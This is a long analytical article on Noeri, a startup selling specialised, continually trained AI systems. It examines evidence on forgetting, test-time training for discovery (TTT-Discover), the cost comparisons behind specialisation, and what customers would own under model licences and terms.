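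A model trained with LoRA can still forget, because a small change to every grid can alter every answer. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, but also forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues trained all the weights, and Joshi and colleagues left low-rank methods for later work, so neither study shows how much LoRA would add to self-distillation or to gentler settings.

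### Memory or weights?

Instead of changing the model's weights, a company could keep its corrections in a searchable file or put them all into a very long prompt. Anyone can read such a file, and deleting an entry fully removes it.

The evidence favours storing facts in a file over training them into the model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a model on natural disasters from 2025, after its original training had ended. With the right Wikipedia article in its prompt, it answered 91% of questions correctly in every detail. Without the article, it reached 89% after SDFT, 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles alone. SDFT came close to the 91%, but it required a set of questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. A model that relied on real search software would score below 91%, though, because this experiment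 always supplied the correct article.

Updating the weights worked better than keeping feedback in the prompt when the lesson was a way of solving a problem. Hübotter and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B nine very hard programming problems and up to 2,750 attempts at each. The model found a solution in 53.2% of runs when SDPO updated its weights, 41.5% when it started afresh each time, and 35.6% when the prompt kept feedback from earlier attempts. The prompt filled up after about a thousand attempts, and the program then dropped the oldest feedback. Nine problems are a small sample, and newer models that accept much longer prompts might narrow the gap.

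Style falls in between. In simulated conversations run by Kleine Buening and colleagues, updating the model's weights worked as well as, and sometimes better than, giving it a prompt that fully described the user's tastes. Such a prompt is easy to write for one user with three preferences, but harder for a purchasing department whose habits nobody has written down.

The wholesaler should probably keep its returns policy and supplier details in a file and consider training only for skills it uses constantly and can't easily describe, such as reading badly laid out invoices.

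It would have little evidence about how such training holds up over months. The longest of these tests of learning from one exchange after another covered 1,500 exchanges, the number of emails the wholesaler's returns desk receives in five days. In that test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences, over 500 exchanges each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, played the user and judged the results. Other runs used more examples, but these came from collections prepared in advance.

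## Can this approach produce scientific discoveries?

Forgetting matters much less in Noeri's second line of business, scientific discovery. A model that finds one useful new protein has succeeded even if it loses other abilities. Noeri wants AI to form hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results, and lists search, reasoning and teams of models among its research topics. The most relevant published evidence is *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), which Choi and Guestrin co-wrote. The paper predates the company by a few months and presents a method called TTT-Discover.

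### One excellent answer

TTT-Discover trains a model on a single problem while the model is trying to solve it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that scores better than the best one known, so one success after 25,599 failures would count, and the quality of the average attempt doesn't matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to produce a model that does well on average, because people will use it repeatedly.

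Suppose a model can speed up a program in two ways. The safe way always matches the current record, which scores 1. The risky way fails nine times out of ten, scoring 0, but otherwise doubles the speed, scoring 2. The average scores are 1 and 0.2, so ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the safe way and never break the record. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

*J* = ln(average of e^(β*R*))

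where *R* is the score and β controls how much the best scores count. With β = 1, the safe way still wins, by 1.0 to 0.5. With β = 3, the risky way wins, by 3.7 to 3.0.

A very large β makes training depend on the best attempt alone, which causes instability early in the run. A small β leaves little to learn from later, when improvements are tiny. The program therefore sets β separately for each starting point by limiting how unequally it can weight the attempts.

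### 25,600 attempts at the same problem

The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained a LoRA add-on through Thinking Machines' Tinker service. Each run had 50 rounds of four steps:

1. Pick eight earlier solutions from an archive.
2. Have the model write 64 new attempts from each one, 512 in all.
3. Run and score the attempts, giving 0 to any that break the rules.
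4. Add the results to the archive and take one training step.

A run costs about $500 on Tinker, or two cents per attempt. Running the programs costs extra, and each program could take up to ten minutes in the mathematics problems.

The choice of starting points matters because a complicated solution may take many small improvements. Like GEPA, TTT-Discover doesn't always build on the best solution so far. It scores each earlier one as

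*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(1 + *T*) / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the best result that anyone starting from that solution has reached, *P* is higher for solutions that rank higher in the archive, *n* counts how often the program has built on the solution or its descendants, and *T* counts all such attempts across solutions. The constant *c* sets the balance between promising solutions and neglected ones. Suppose solution A has *Q* = 0.9, *P* = 0.6 and 20 earlier attempts, while B has *Q* = 0.7, *P* = 0.4 and 4 earlier attempts. With *c* = 1, A scores 1.04 and B scores 1.10, so the program builds on B next.

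### The results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported every problem they attempted. These are most of the results, with the best score in each row in bold:

| Problem | Better | Best human | Best earlier AI | Same model, 25,600 independent tries | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | **0.380876** |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | **1.50287** |
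| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | **0.9610** | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an A100 chip (µs) | Lower | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | **2,198** |
| TriMul on an H100 chip (µs) | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | **1,161** |
| MLA-Decode on an MI300X chip (µs) | Lower | **1,654** | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder fishing contest | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | **567,062** |
| AtCoder planning contest (millions) | Higher | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | **848.41** |
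| Cleaning up blood-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | **0.71** |

Paul Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem in 1955. It involves splitting the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two groups of equal size, subtracting every number in the second group from every number in the first, and counting how often each difference appears. The goal is to make the most common difference appear as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while with {1, 4} and {2, 3} no difference appears more than once. As *n* grows, the best possible count approaches a fixed fraction of *n*, and mathematicians want to know that fraction.

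Any valid construction proves an upper limit on the fraction. TTT-Discover lowered the best known limit by 0.000048, 16 times the previous AI improvement. The fraction is known to exceed 0.379005, so the result closed about 2.5% of the gap between the upper and lower limits. Independent attempts by the untrained model had also beaten the old record, accounting for more than a third of the gain. Davide Torlo, a mathematician at La Sapienza in Rome, reviewed the constructions and noted that checking them is straightforward.

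Agents soon beat the records. Together AI's *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (2026) reports that by April 2026 they had lowered the Erdős limit again, to 0.380871, and very slightly improved the first autocorrelation bound.

The gains in GPU code were larger. TriMul is an operation inside AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The model trained only on timings from H100 chips, but its TriMul program was also fast on the older A100, taking less than half as long as the best human entry. The contest's organizers found that it used much the same strategy as the best human programs but carried it out better, chiefly by combining steps to reduce memory traffic. They warned that its less precise numbers could cause problems in full-scale use. On MLA-Decode, an operation from DeepSeek's software, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry.

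In the fishing contest, contestants write a program that draws a net around as many of the right fish as possible. TTT-Discover started from another AI's program that would have placed fifth, and its improved version would have won by 65 points out of about 567,000. This counts as a discovery under the paper's definition, though few scientists would call it one. Both contests were already over, so the first places are hypothetical.

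The biology problem was also a software task. When researchers measure which genes individual cells are using, they miss many of the molecules, and a program has to estimate what is missing. The benchmark hides some of the observed molecules and tests how well the program predicts them. TTT-Discover started from MAGIC, a widely used program, and improved the score from 0.64 to 0.71 on blood cells and 0.73 on a second dataset. Eric Sun, the MIT professor who reviewed this result, cautioned that better scores may not produce new biological insights. Nobody had tested the program on the biological questions researchers would use it to answer.

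### AlphaEvolve searches without training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, set several of the AI records that TTT-Discover had to beat. It works on a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model alters some of the better ones and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The prompts change as better programs appear, but the model's weights stay the same.

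An experiment on TriMul helps separate the effect of reusing solutions from the effect of training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave each version the same number of attempts and recorded its fastest program:

| Version | Fastest program (µs) |
|---|---|
| Independent tries, no training | 5,352 |
| Training, but no reuse of earlier solutions | 5,274 |
| Reuse, but no training | 2,061 |
| Reuse, with training on the average score | 1,986 |
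| Reuse, with training that favours the best scores | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions accounted for more than half of the improvement, and training did almost nothing without it. Of these five versions, only the last beat the best human time of 1,371 microseconds, though another version with the same training and a simpler rule for choosing starting points also beat it, at 1,329. The training objective accounted for nearly all of the difference in the last two rows, since training on the average score barely improved on search alone. The table seems to show one run of each version, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences.

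Training mattered less on other problems. On the cell data, OpenEvolve, a free imitation of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70 and 0.71 with the same model and no training, close to TTT-Discover's 0.71 and 0.73. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also used open-weight models without training them, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. A research group with a new problem should therefore try search alone first, and train the model if the scores stop rising.

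Favouring top scores can also make the model abandon promising ideas too early. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Pan Lu of Noeri's founding team, tries to prevent this with a reward for curiosity. A second, smaller network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token. The model earns a bonus when it chooses a token to which it assigned a lower probability and the network predicts the resulting change badly.

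Feng and colleagues reran TTT-Discover with three sizes of Qwen3 and compared its average over three runs with CURIO's. CURIO did better on five of six mathematics problems, by as much as 18.3%, and matched the best known result on the sixth. It also improved the cell-data scores at every model size. Its programs differed more from one another than TTT-Discover's did, although the team acknowledges that differences in code don't prove the ideas are new.

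All of these methods still need someone to decide what to score. AlphaEvolve's expert users spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). A figure like $500 per run doesn't include that work.

### When each test takes a week

TTT-Discover needs a score that can rise gradually because, as with GRPO, the model learns nothing when all its attempts score 0. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restrict the method to problems with a continuous score and call extending it to other problems the most important direction for future work.

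It also needs the score quickly. A laboratory that tests 96 protein designs a week, the number that fits on a common type of plate, would take more than five years to test the 25,600 attempts in one TTT-Discover run. Even if it could test all 512 designs from a round at once, 50 weekly rounds would take almost a year. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a protein design competition that offers laboratory tests for just over 5,000 designs across all entrants, about a fifth of the number in one run.

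Laboratory measurements are also noisy. If 512 designs were equally good and measurements typically varied by 10%, the best-looking design would appear about 30% better than average by chance. A method that favours the highest scores would then train the model to imitate that design, even though it was no better than the others. Retesting the top designs would catch many such mistakes, but each retest would take the place of a test of a new design.

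Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes the same contrast. A computer can check a candidate in mathematics or programming almost for free, often as soon as it appears, while each test in biology is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik calls the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

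Part of that loop already works in protein design. Biohub (2026) announced open models that design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, and reported that the designs worked in laboratory experiments. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the proteins had to function outside the computer. But the system Noeri describes would also have to learn from failed designs and use that knowledge to choose the next experiment.

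### The standard in late 2026

Frontier models have made much larger discoveries than the ones above. In October 2026, an internal Claude model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Trying all the settings takes 2^*n* steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but under the hypothesis, the exponent for any method must still grow in proportion to *n*.

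Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. The model found the core of the algorithm without human input, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirms the result. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

The search took 14 million output tokens. A TTT-Discover run uses about 410 million, or 29 times as many, at an average of 16,000 per attempt. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size or running cost, so the token counts don't show which search was cheaper. But they weaken one of Noeri's reasons for using small models, that discovery requires enormous numbers of attempts, because a better model may need far fewer.

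TTT-Discover in its current form would also struggle with a problem like this. There is no obvious score to improve, because a nearly correct proof doesn't count as 98% of a theorem.

But frontier models don't reliably solve such problems on a small budget. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* collected 68 of Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AIs $300 for each one. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Anyone could still solve the rest, with or without AI, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved since the benchmark began.

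Their progress isn't limited to mathematics. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to complete a particle-physics calculation that seemed too large to complete. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) recounts how Claude did it within about a month. In September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports an objection to describing AI as the discoverer, on the grounds that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools.

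### Where a small system could still help

A small, specialised system makes the most sense for a problem that a computer can score quickly and that is worth solving even for one organization, such as planning the plumbing wholesaler's delivery routes. A program can calculate the total driving time of any plan, a small improvement saves money every day, and the wholesaler doesn't need a method that works for anyone else. The savings could quickly cover a run's $500 model cost.

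Some evidence suggests that even very small models can do this. With Qwen3-8B instead of gpt-oss-120b, TTT-Discover matched the best known ways of packing 26 and 32 circles into a square. It also scored 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation problem, just better than AlphaEvolve's original 1.50530. But on the Erdős problem it reached only 0.380932, slightly worse than the best human result. The competing systems used models such as Gemini 2.0 and GPT-5, so these results don't show how TTT-Discover would compare with a frontier model from late 2026.

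Anthropic or OpenAI could also train a frontier model on a single problem at test time, so the advantage isn't limited to small models. The results give little evidence about whether Noeri can deliver the AI it promises, one that keeps improving. Each TTT-Discover run is meant to solve one problem, and the experiments didn't test whether the trained model was any better at the next one.

Protein design offers Noeri a different opportunity, because general language models already rely on specialised models there. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude designed binders by directing open-source models that design proteins and predict their structures, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing for each target. Anthropic later had Claude rewrite more than 30 such models to run faster, and in just under four weeks it made them about four times as fast on average. This supports Noeri's view that several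 specialised models can work together, but a frontier model can also direct and improve them, and anyone can use the improved versions.

Noeri's best opportunity may therefore be a model trained on one laboratory's unpublished measurements. Noeri could use it to score thousands of designs at almost no cost and send the best 96 to the laboratory each week. But a search that large will also find designs that the model wrongly rates as excellent, so the laboratory would have to test some of the apparent winners every week and retrain the model on the failures.

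## Can a small specialised AI beat the best general models for less money?

Customers do have to choose between an expensive model and worse results, but the choice is less strict than Guestrin makes it sound when he presents Noeri as a way out of it. In the tests that Noeri published a week after its launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.1% on finance and law tasks at its low effort setting and 55.4% at a much higher one, which lets it reason more before it answers. The higher setting gained 3.3 points but cost four times as much, at 52 cents a task instead of 13.

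Switching to a different general model sometimes made more difference. On biology research tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 81.4% for 13 cents, while Opus 5.5 scored 70.3% at best, for 54 cents. Moving from Opus to Sol would have given a laboratory better results for about a quarter of the money, without training anything. Noeri's approach therefore has to beat the other general models a customer could switch to, including the cheap ones.

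### The microbiology project

According to Choi, a small AI beat a leading general model before Noeri existed, in a Stanford microbiology and immunology project that partly inspired the company. Dina reports that the small AI had learned to use other models and beat GPT-5 on the team's task. According to SiliconANGLE, it learned to use OpenAI's older models, and Choi and Guestrin then fine-tuned it until it outperformed GPT-5.

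It isn't clear from this whether the small model passed questions to the older models or had learned through fine-tuning to answer them itself. The team could have stopped paying OpenAI only if the small model answered by itself; otherwise, they still paid for every answer. Noeri has not published the task, the scores or the savings. ToolOrchestra (Su et al.) is the closest match among Choi's papers. It found that its small model outperformed GPT-5 at any given budget, but on general benchmarks rather than a specialised task.

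The story is plausible, since other researchers have built similar systems. *SciOrch* (2026) uses an open-weight model with eight billion weights to break up science questions and send the parts to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 16 include both expensive and cheaper models, so that the small model can learn when a cheaper one will do. The small model's training set had only 176 questions. A model half its size failed in early trials because it couldn't break the questions up properly.

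GPT-5 is also an older model. OpenAI released it in August 2025, according to *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025), and has released several better models since. Beating GPT-5 on one team's task is weak evidence that a small specialised AI can beat today's best general models.

For some work in the same field, a laboratory may be able to use a cheap general model without training it further. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared general models with experts at assessing papers on whether particular microbes cause cancer. The scores of both GPT-5 and its cheapest version, GPT-5 Nano, were statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The smaller models invented facts more often, though still rarely, and judging a study's methods remained a weakness. *Small Language Models Can Use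 Nuanced Reasoning For Health Science Research Classification* (Dawood, Sekyi and Bassett, 2025) tested unspecialised open-weight models with at most eight billion weights on papers about a virus that may play a part in breast cancer. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 classified the papers better than GPT-5 did, although they weren't the best in the whole comparison.

### Trained models against general ones

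The argument for small models is older than Noeri. Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive, and that a model with seven billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the model calls in three open-source agents, but they didn't test this by replacing the models. NVIDIA now has a stake in Noeri.

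Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, compared a small specialised model with GPT-4o and GPT-5 at deciding whether scientific evidence supports a medical claim. Kumar fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, using a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. The training set had 1,008 examples, a number many companies could collect. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o and GPT-5 by up to 12% on F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses, and cost 44.5 times less.

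Kumar also found that the structure of SciFact, one of the two datasets, reveals some of the answers, which inflates the scores of models trained on it. GPT-5 apparently answered without examples, so it could not learn these clues, which may explain part of the small model's lead. Models trained on sounder data did keep their skill when Kumar tested them on the other dataset. A company's own records can contain similar clues. If clerks at the plumbing wholesaler have always rejected one supplier's invoices, a model may learn to reject invoices by the supplier's name instead of the underlying reason.

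A comparison can also favour the small model because of how the large one is set up. The medical newsletter AI-Rx describes ATHENA-R1, an agent with eight billion weights from Harvard, Oxford and the Broad Institute that looks up evidence with 212 biomedical tools before it recommends a treatment. It reportedly reasoned better than GPT-5, which had the same tools but used them only about 1% of the time. Training a model to look things up clearly helped, but adding one sentence that firmly told GPT-5 to use the tools might have closed some of the gap.

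The makers of general models specialise them too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) describes a model for life-science research, available to organisations that OpenAI approves. It used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on genomics, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). At the same price per token, that would cut the cost by 31%, a useful saving but much smaller than Kumar's.

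### Noeri's eight tests

Noeri's own comparison is the most recent and the broadest. It set versions from its improvement loop against Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on eight benchmarks. The table gives the higher-scoring of the two general models and Noeri's highest-scoring version, with the cost per task:

| Test | Best general score | Cost | Best Noeri score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | Opus, 55.4% | $0.52 | 66.0% | $0.13 |
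| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | Opus, 35.8% | $0.39 | 50.4% | $0.02 |
| Harvey LAB (law) | Opus, 18.5% | $6.40 | 40.5% | $0.92 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | Opus, 56.0% | $0.35 | 67.8% | $0.49 |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | Sol, 61.0% | $0.012 | 66.1% | $0.024 |
| MLCR (medical records) | Opus, 79.9% | $0.15 | 79.9% | $0.02 |
| DrugDiscoveryBench (drug discovery) | Sol, 75.8% | $0.42 | 75.7% | $0.30 |
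| LabBench2 (biology research) | Sol, 81.4% | $0.13 | 80.0% | $0.08 |

The first four leads are larger than two standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. The healthcare lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the last three tests are effectively ties. Noeri's top version cost more than the general model on AutomationBench and HealthBench, but on both tests another Noeri version scored at least as well as the general model for less money. If tests outside the company confirm these results, Guestrin's claim is right for several kinds of office work.

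However, they don't show that a small AI beats the best general models. Anthropic also sells Fable, which is more capable than Opus, and OpenAI sells Astra, which is more capable than Sol. Noeri chose Opus and Sol for the comparison as the models most teams deploy.

The model Noeri usually starts from, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, isn't small either. It has 552 billion weights. It is cheap partly because of its mixture-of-experts design, in which the computer uses only some of the weights for each token. But all the weights still have to be in memory, and at two bytes each they take up 1.1 terabytes, about 70 times as much as a model with eight billion weights. The wholesaler could download the model for free but would probably rent the machines to run it.

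Before the loop improved it, DeepSeek's model already reached 88% of Opus's best score on PRBench at about a twenty-ninth of the cost. Noeri's cheapest version added 8.7 points for another third of a cent. Nearly all the saving therefore came from choosing a cheap general model, while the loop improved quality. This still answers half of Guestrin's dilemma, because using the cheaper model no longer means getting worse results.

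Opus and Sol appear to have run as sold, without prompt improvement, though methods such as GEPA can help closed models too. A fairer test of specialisation would put every model through the improvement loop. The costs per task also seem to exclude what Noeri spent searching for each version, which a customer would have to pay for in some form.

### The general models get cheaper

A specialised model can lose its lead quickly. In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights, on 363 billion tokens of financial text and almost as much general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tests. Within months, researchers at Queen's University in Ontario and J.P. Morgan found that OpenAI's general model GPT-4 did better on most of the public ones.

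Bloomberg had started from random weights, so it would have had to pay for everything again to repeat the work on a better design. Noeri starts from an open-weight model and can run its loop on the next one, so better cheap models help Noeri too, provided the customer pays for another round of tuning and testing.

Those rounds could come often. *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026), a science blog post, reports scores on GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems, mostly in genomics, that each take several dependent steps of statistical analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 12% and its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%. A specialised system at 20% would have gone from 8 points ahead of OpenAI's model to almost 9 points behind.

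Prices have fallen just as fast. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outscored the company's previous flagship, a model three times its size, at about a quarter of the price per token (24/7 Wall St., *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model*, 2026). In *Small Models Have Arrived*, French-Owen (2026) writes that a favourite test, having a model research a person online and build them a daily news site, used to cost about $1. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, it costs about 10 cents, and the results are "pretty decent". This tenfold drop required no training, though the figures are one developer's informal estimate.

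Current prices leave very little to save on short tasks. Franzen (2026), reporting on the launch of V4.1 Flash for VentureBeat, lists DeepSeek's off-peak rates per million tokens: $0.15 for new text the model reads, $0.60 for text it writes, and $0.003 for text it has read recently and stored. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads 35,000 stored tokens of instructions and tool descriptions for each invoice, plus 5,000 new ones, and writes 2,000:

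(35,000 × $0.003 + 5,000 × $0.15 + 2,000 × $0.60) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.002

Processing the wholesaler's 5,000 invoices with a general model would cost about $10 a month, or $20 at peak rates. A specialised model can't save more than that, so the case for building one would have to be that it makes fewer mistakes.

### When does building one pay?

Longer tasks on expensive models are a different matter. Suppose a specialised system costs $90,000 to build, and each task costs $0.50 with a general model and $0.05 with the specialised one. These are invented figures, though the prices per task resemble some of Noeri's. The number of tasks needed to recover the money is

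building cost ÷ (general price − specialised price) = $90,000 ÷ $0.45 = 200,000

If the general model's price halves, the saving per task falls to $0.20 and the break-even point rises to 450,000 tasks. A company with 5,000 such tasks a month would take seven and a half years to break even, instead of three years and four months.

It may never get there. If both prices halve every year, the company saves $27,000 in the first year, $13,500 in the second and so on, and the total never reaches $54,000.

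The system also needs upkeep, because somebody has to collect fresh test cases, review proposed changes and retest old skills. With upkeep at $2,000 a month, the time to recover the $90,000 depends heavily on volume:

| Tasks per month | General model at $0.50 | General model at $0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 360 months | Never |
| 20,000 | 13 months | 45 months |
| 100,000 | 2 months | 5 months |

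Mistakes can matter more than any of this. In the earlier example, a wrongly passed invoice cost the wholesaler $400. If the specialised system passes one more bad invoice per thousand than the general model, that adds $0.40 to the average cost of a task and leaves a saving of 5 cents. It then takes 1.8 million tasks to break even. If it passes one fewer per thousand, the saving rises to 85 cents and the break-even point falls to 106,000 tasks.

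A small difference in error rates is hard to measure. If one system wrongly passes two invoices in a thousand and another passes one in a thousand, each system needs about 12,000 checked invoices before the gap reaches two standard errors. A buyer will usually have to decide without knowing which system makes fewer errors, and should be suspicious of a cost comparison that counts only the price of the model.

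### Tasks that suit a specialised system

In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), says companies should match the level of intelligence and effort to each task. He applies George Stigler's 1961 finding that a buyer should keep looking for a better price until another search costs more than it is likely to save. By that reasoning, a specialised system makes sense for work that a company does in large volumes, that changes slowly and that someone can check.

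Reading medical files for insurance claims could be such a task. On MLCR, Noeri's cheapest version scored 79.3% at about half a cent per file, and Opus scored 79.9% at 15 cents. The difference in score could easily be due to chance. A firm with 200,000 files a month would save about $28,000 a month, enough to recover $90,000 in a little over three months, not counting upkeep. It should first run the untrained DeepSeek model on the same files, in case that does nearly as well.

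In legal work, quality probably matters more than the model's price. Per thousand tasks on Harvey LAB, Noeri's best version fully passed 220 more than Opus and cost about $5,500 less. The extra passes are worth more than the saving if each one spares the firm over $25 of a lawyer's time. But it still failed about six tasks in ten, so a lawyer would have to read every draft.

The claim is least plausible for rare or varied work. A company that asks fifty different questions a week has too few examples of each to train or test a model on, and it can easily afford a dollar per answer. The wholesaler's invoices are repetitive enough, but they cost only a fifth of a cent each to process, so the wholesaler would do better to spend an afternoon improving the prompt.

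## What would a customer own, and would many AIs be better than a few?

A company may want a specialised system even if it saves little money, because the company would own it. Noeri tells customers that their AIs will "remain entirely yours", a promise that covers data, workflows and models. The promise is worth more for some of these than for others, because other companies have some control over several parts of the system.

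### What the customer could take away

Instructions, tools and orchestration are the easiest parts for a customer to own because they are text and ordinary programs. The plumbing wholesaler could copy them to its own computers and give them to another supplier. They might work less well with a different model, though GEPA's prompts kept most of their benefit when Agrawal and colleagues used them with a second model.

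Weights trained from an open-weight model come with that model's licence. DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, from the same year, also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Meta's Llama licences require companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The wholesaler would never reach any of these limits, though a large bank might reach Moonshot's. Terms can change between versions, so someone has to read them again each time the loop starts training from a new base model.

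A customer that trains only a LoRA add-on also needs its own copy of the base model, because the add-on doesn't work without it. It is unclear whether anyone can own weights the way they own a book's text, because US copyright protects the work of human authors and a training program calculates weights automatically. If copyright doesn't apply, the wholesaler relies on keeping the weights secret and on its contracts, including the one with Noeri.

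A fine-tuned closed model is closer to a rental, since the customer can use it only while the maker keeps it running. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its original GPT-3 models in January 2024. Customers who had fine-tuned them had to train replacements on newer models.

### Owning the answers without being free to train on them

OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers own what the models write for them, but restrict what they may do with it. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its products. The terms made exceptions for programs that only sort or classify data and stay inside the customer's company, and for fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its service without approval to build a competing product, including by training competing models.

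These terms matter because distillation depends on another model's outputs. Suppose the wholesaler's returns desk has run on Claude for a year, and the wholesaler owns the hundred thousand replies in its logs. If it trains an open-weight model on those replies and stops paying Anthropic, the new model might count as a competing model. A model that answers one firm's returns emails hardly competes with Claude in the market, but it replaces Claude at that firm, so a lawyer should look at the contract before the wholesaler trains it. Noeri is in a more awkward position than the wholesaler because it sells model-building as a service.

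The company can avoid the problem by using an open-weight teacher model whose licence allows distillation, as R1's does, or by training on its clerks' own replies and corrections, which no AI company has any claim to.

### If the base model is Chinese

Noeri's published tests all started from Chinese models, which some buyers might not accept for security reasons. The wholesaler could still sell valves to builders, but might have to replace its agent before bidding to supply a naval base. It would keep its prompts and tools, but any weights it had trained would be useless for that contract, and an add-on made for DeepSeek's model wouldn't fit an American one. It could still use its clerks' corrections and the invoices with known answers to train and test the replacement. Those records, which the customer owned before Noeri arrived, are probably the most durable thing it owns.

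### The consultant who advises everyone

Choi and Guestrin make their larger case for ownership in an essay, *The Plural of Intelligence*. In a passage Wheatley quotes, they compare a centralised AI to a consultant who also advises every competitor, can change the terms at will and can never join the staff. They argue that few companies would build their core operations around such a consultant.

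The complaint about changing terms is sound, as OpenAI's GPT-3 customers found. The complaint about competitors is weaker, because companies already rent email, databases and accounting software from suppliers that serve their rivals. A model with fixed weights can't leak one customer's secrets to another unless its maker trains on them, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business customers' data by default. Several rival companies also make frontier models, so a dissatisfied customer can leave, and the comparison would fit better in a future with one dominant AI than it does in 2026.

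It also fits Noeri to some extent. Noeri will presumably work for firms that compete with each other, and its list of what customers keep doesn't mention the software that runs the improvement loop. A wholesaler that left would keep a working agent but need someone else to improve it. A harder question is whether Noeri can use what it learns at one wholesaler, such as that a certain supplier hides its delivery charges, at the next. Carrying nothing over would waste much of what Noeri learned, but carrying lessons over would help a customer's competitors. A customer would want to look for the clause in its contract that settles this.

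### Three kinds of pluralism

The founders also warn that if there were only one superintelligence, the whole world would share its blind spots. Choi has worked for years on a related problem, how a model can represent people who disagree. Delphi's critics had objected that a single verdict can't do this, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which Taylor Sorensen wrote with Choi and others, sets out three ways a model could do it better.

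A shop might ask a model whether to refund a builder who has opened the box. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, for instance yes because the part is unused, and no because the shop can no longer sell it as new. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.) A steerable model's answer faithfully reflects whatever perspective it is given, such as this wholesaler's policy. A distributional model's answers match those of a population, so if 60% of people in the trade would give the refund, its answer is yes 60% of the time.

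Noeri's customers mainly need steerability. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) makes a similar point about organisations in general, and warns about how to test for it. In one of its experiments, models got a similar share of decisions right even though they differed greatly in how well their reasoning followed an organisation's policy. A returns agent could therefore agree with the clerks on nearly every past email for the wrong reasons, and the wholesaler would find out only when an unusual case arrived.

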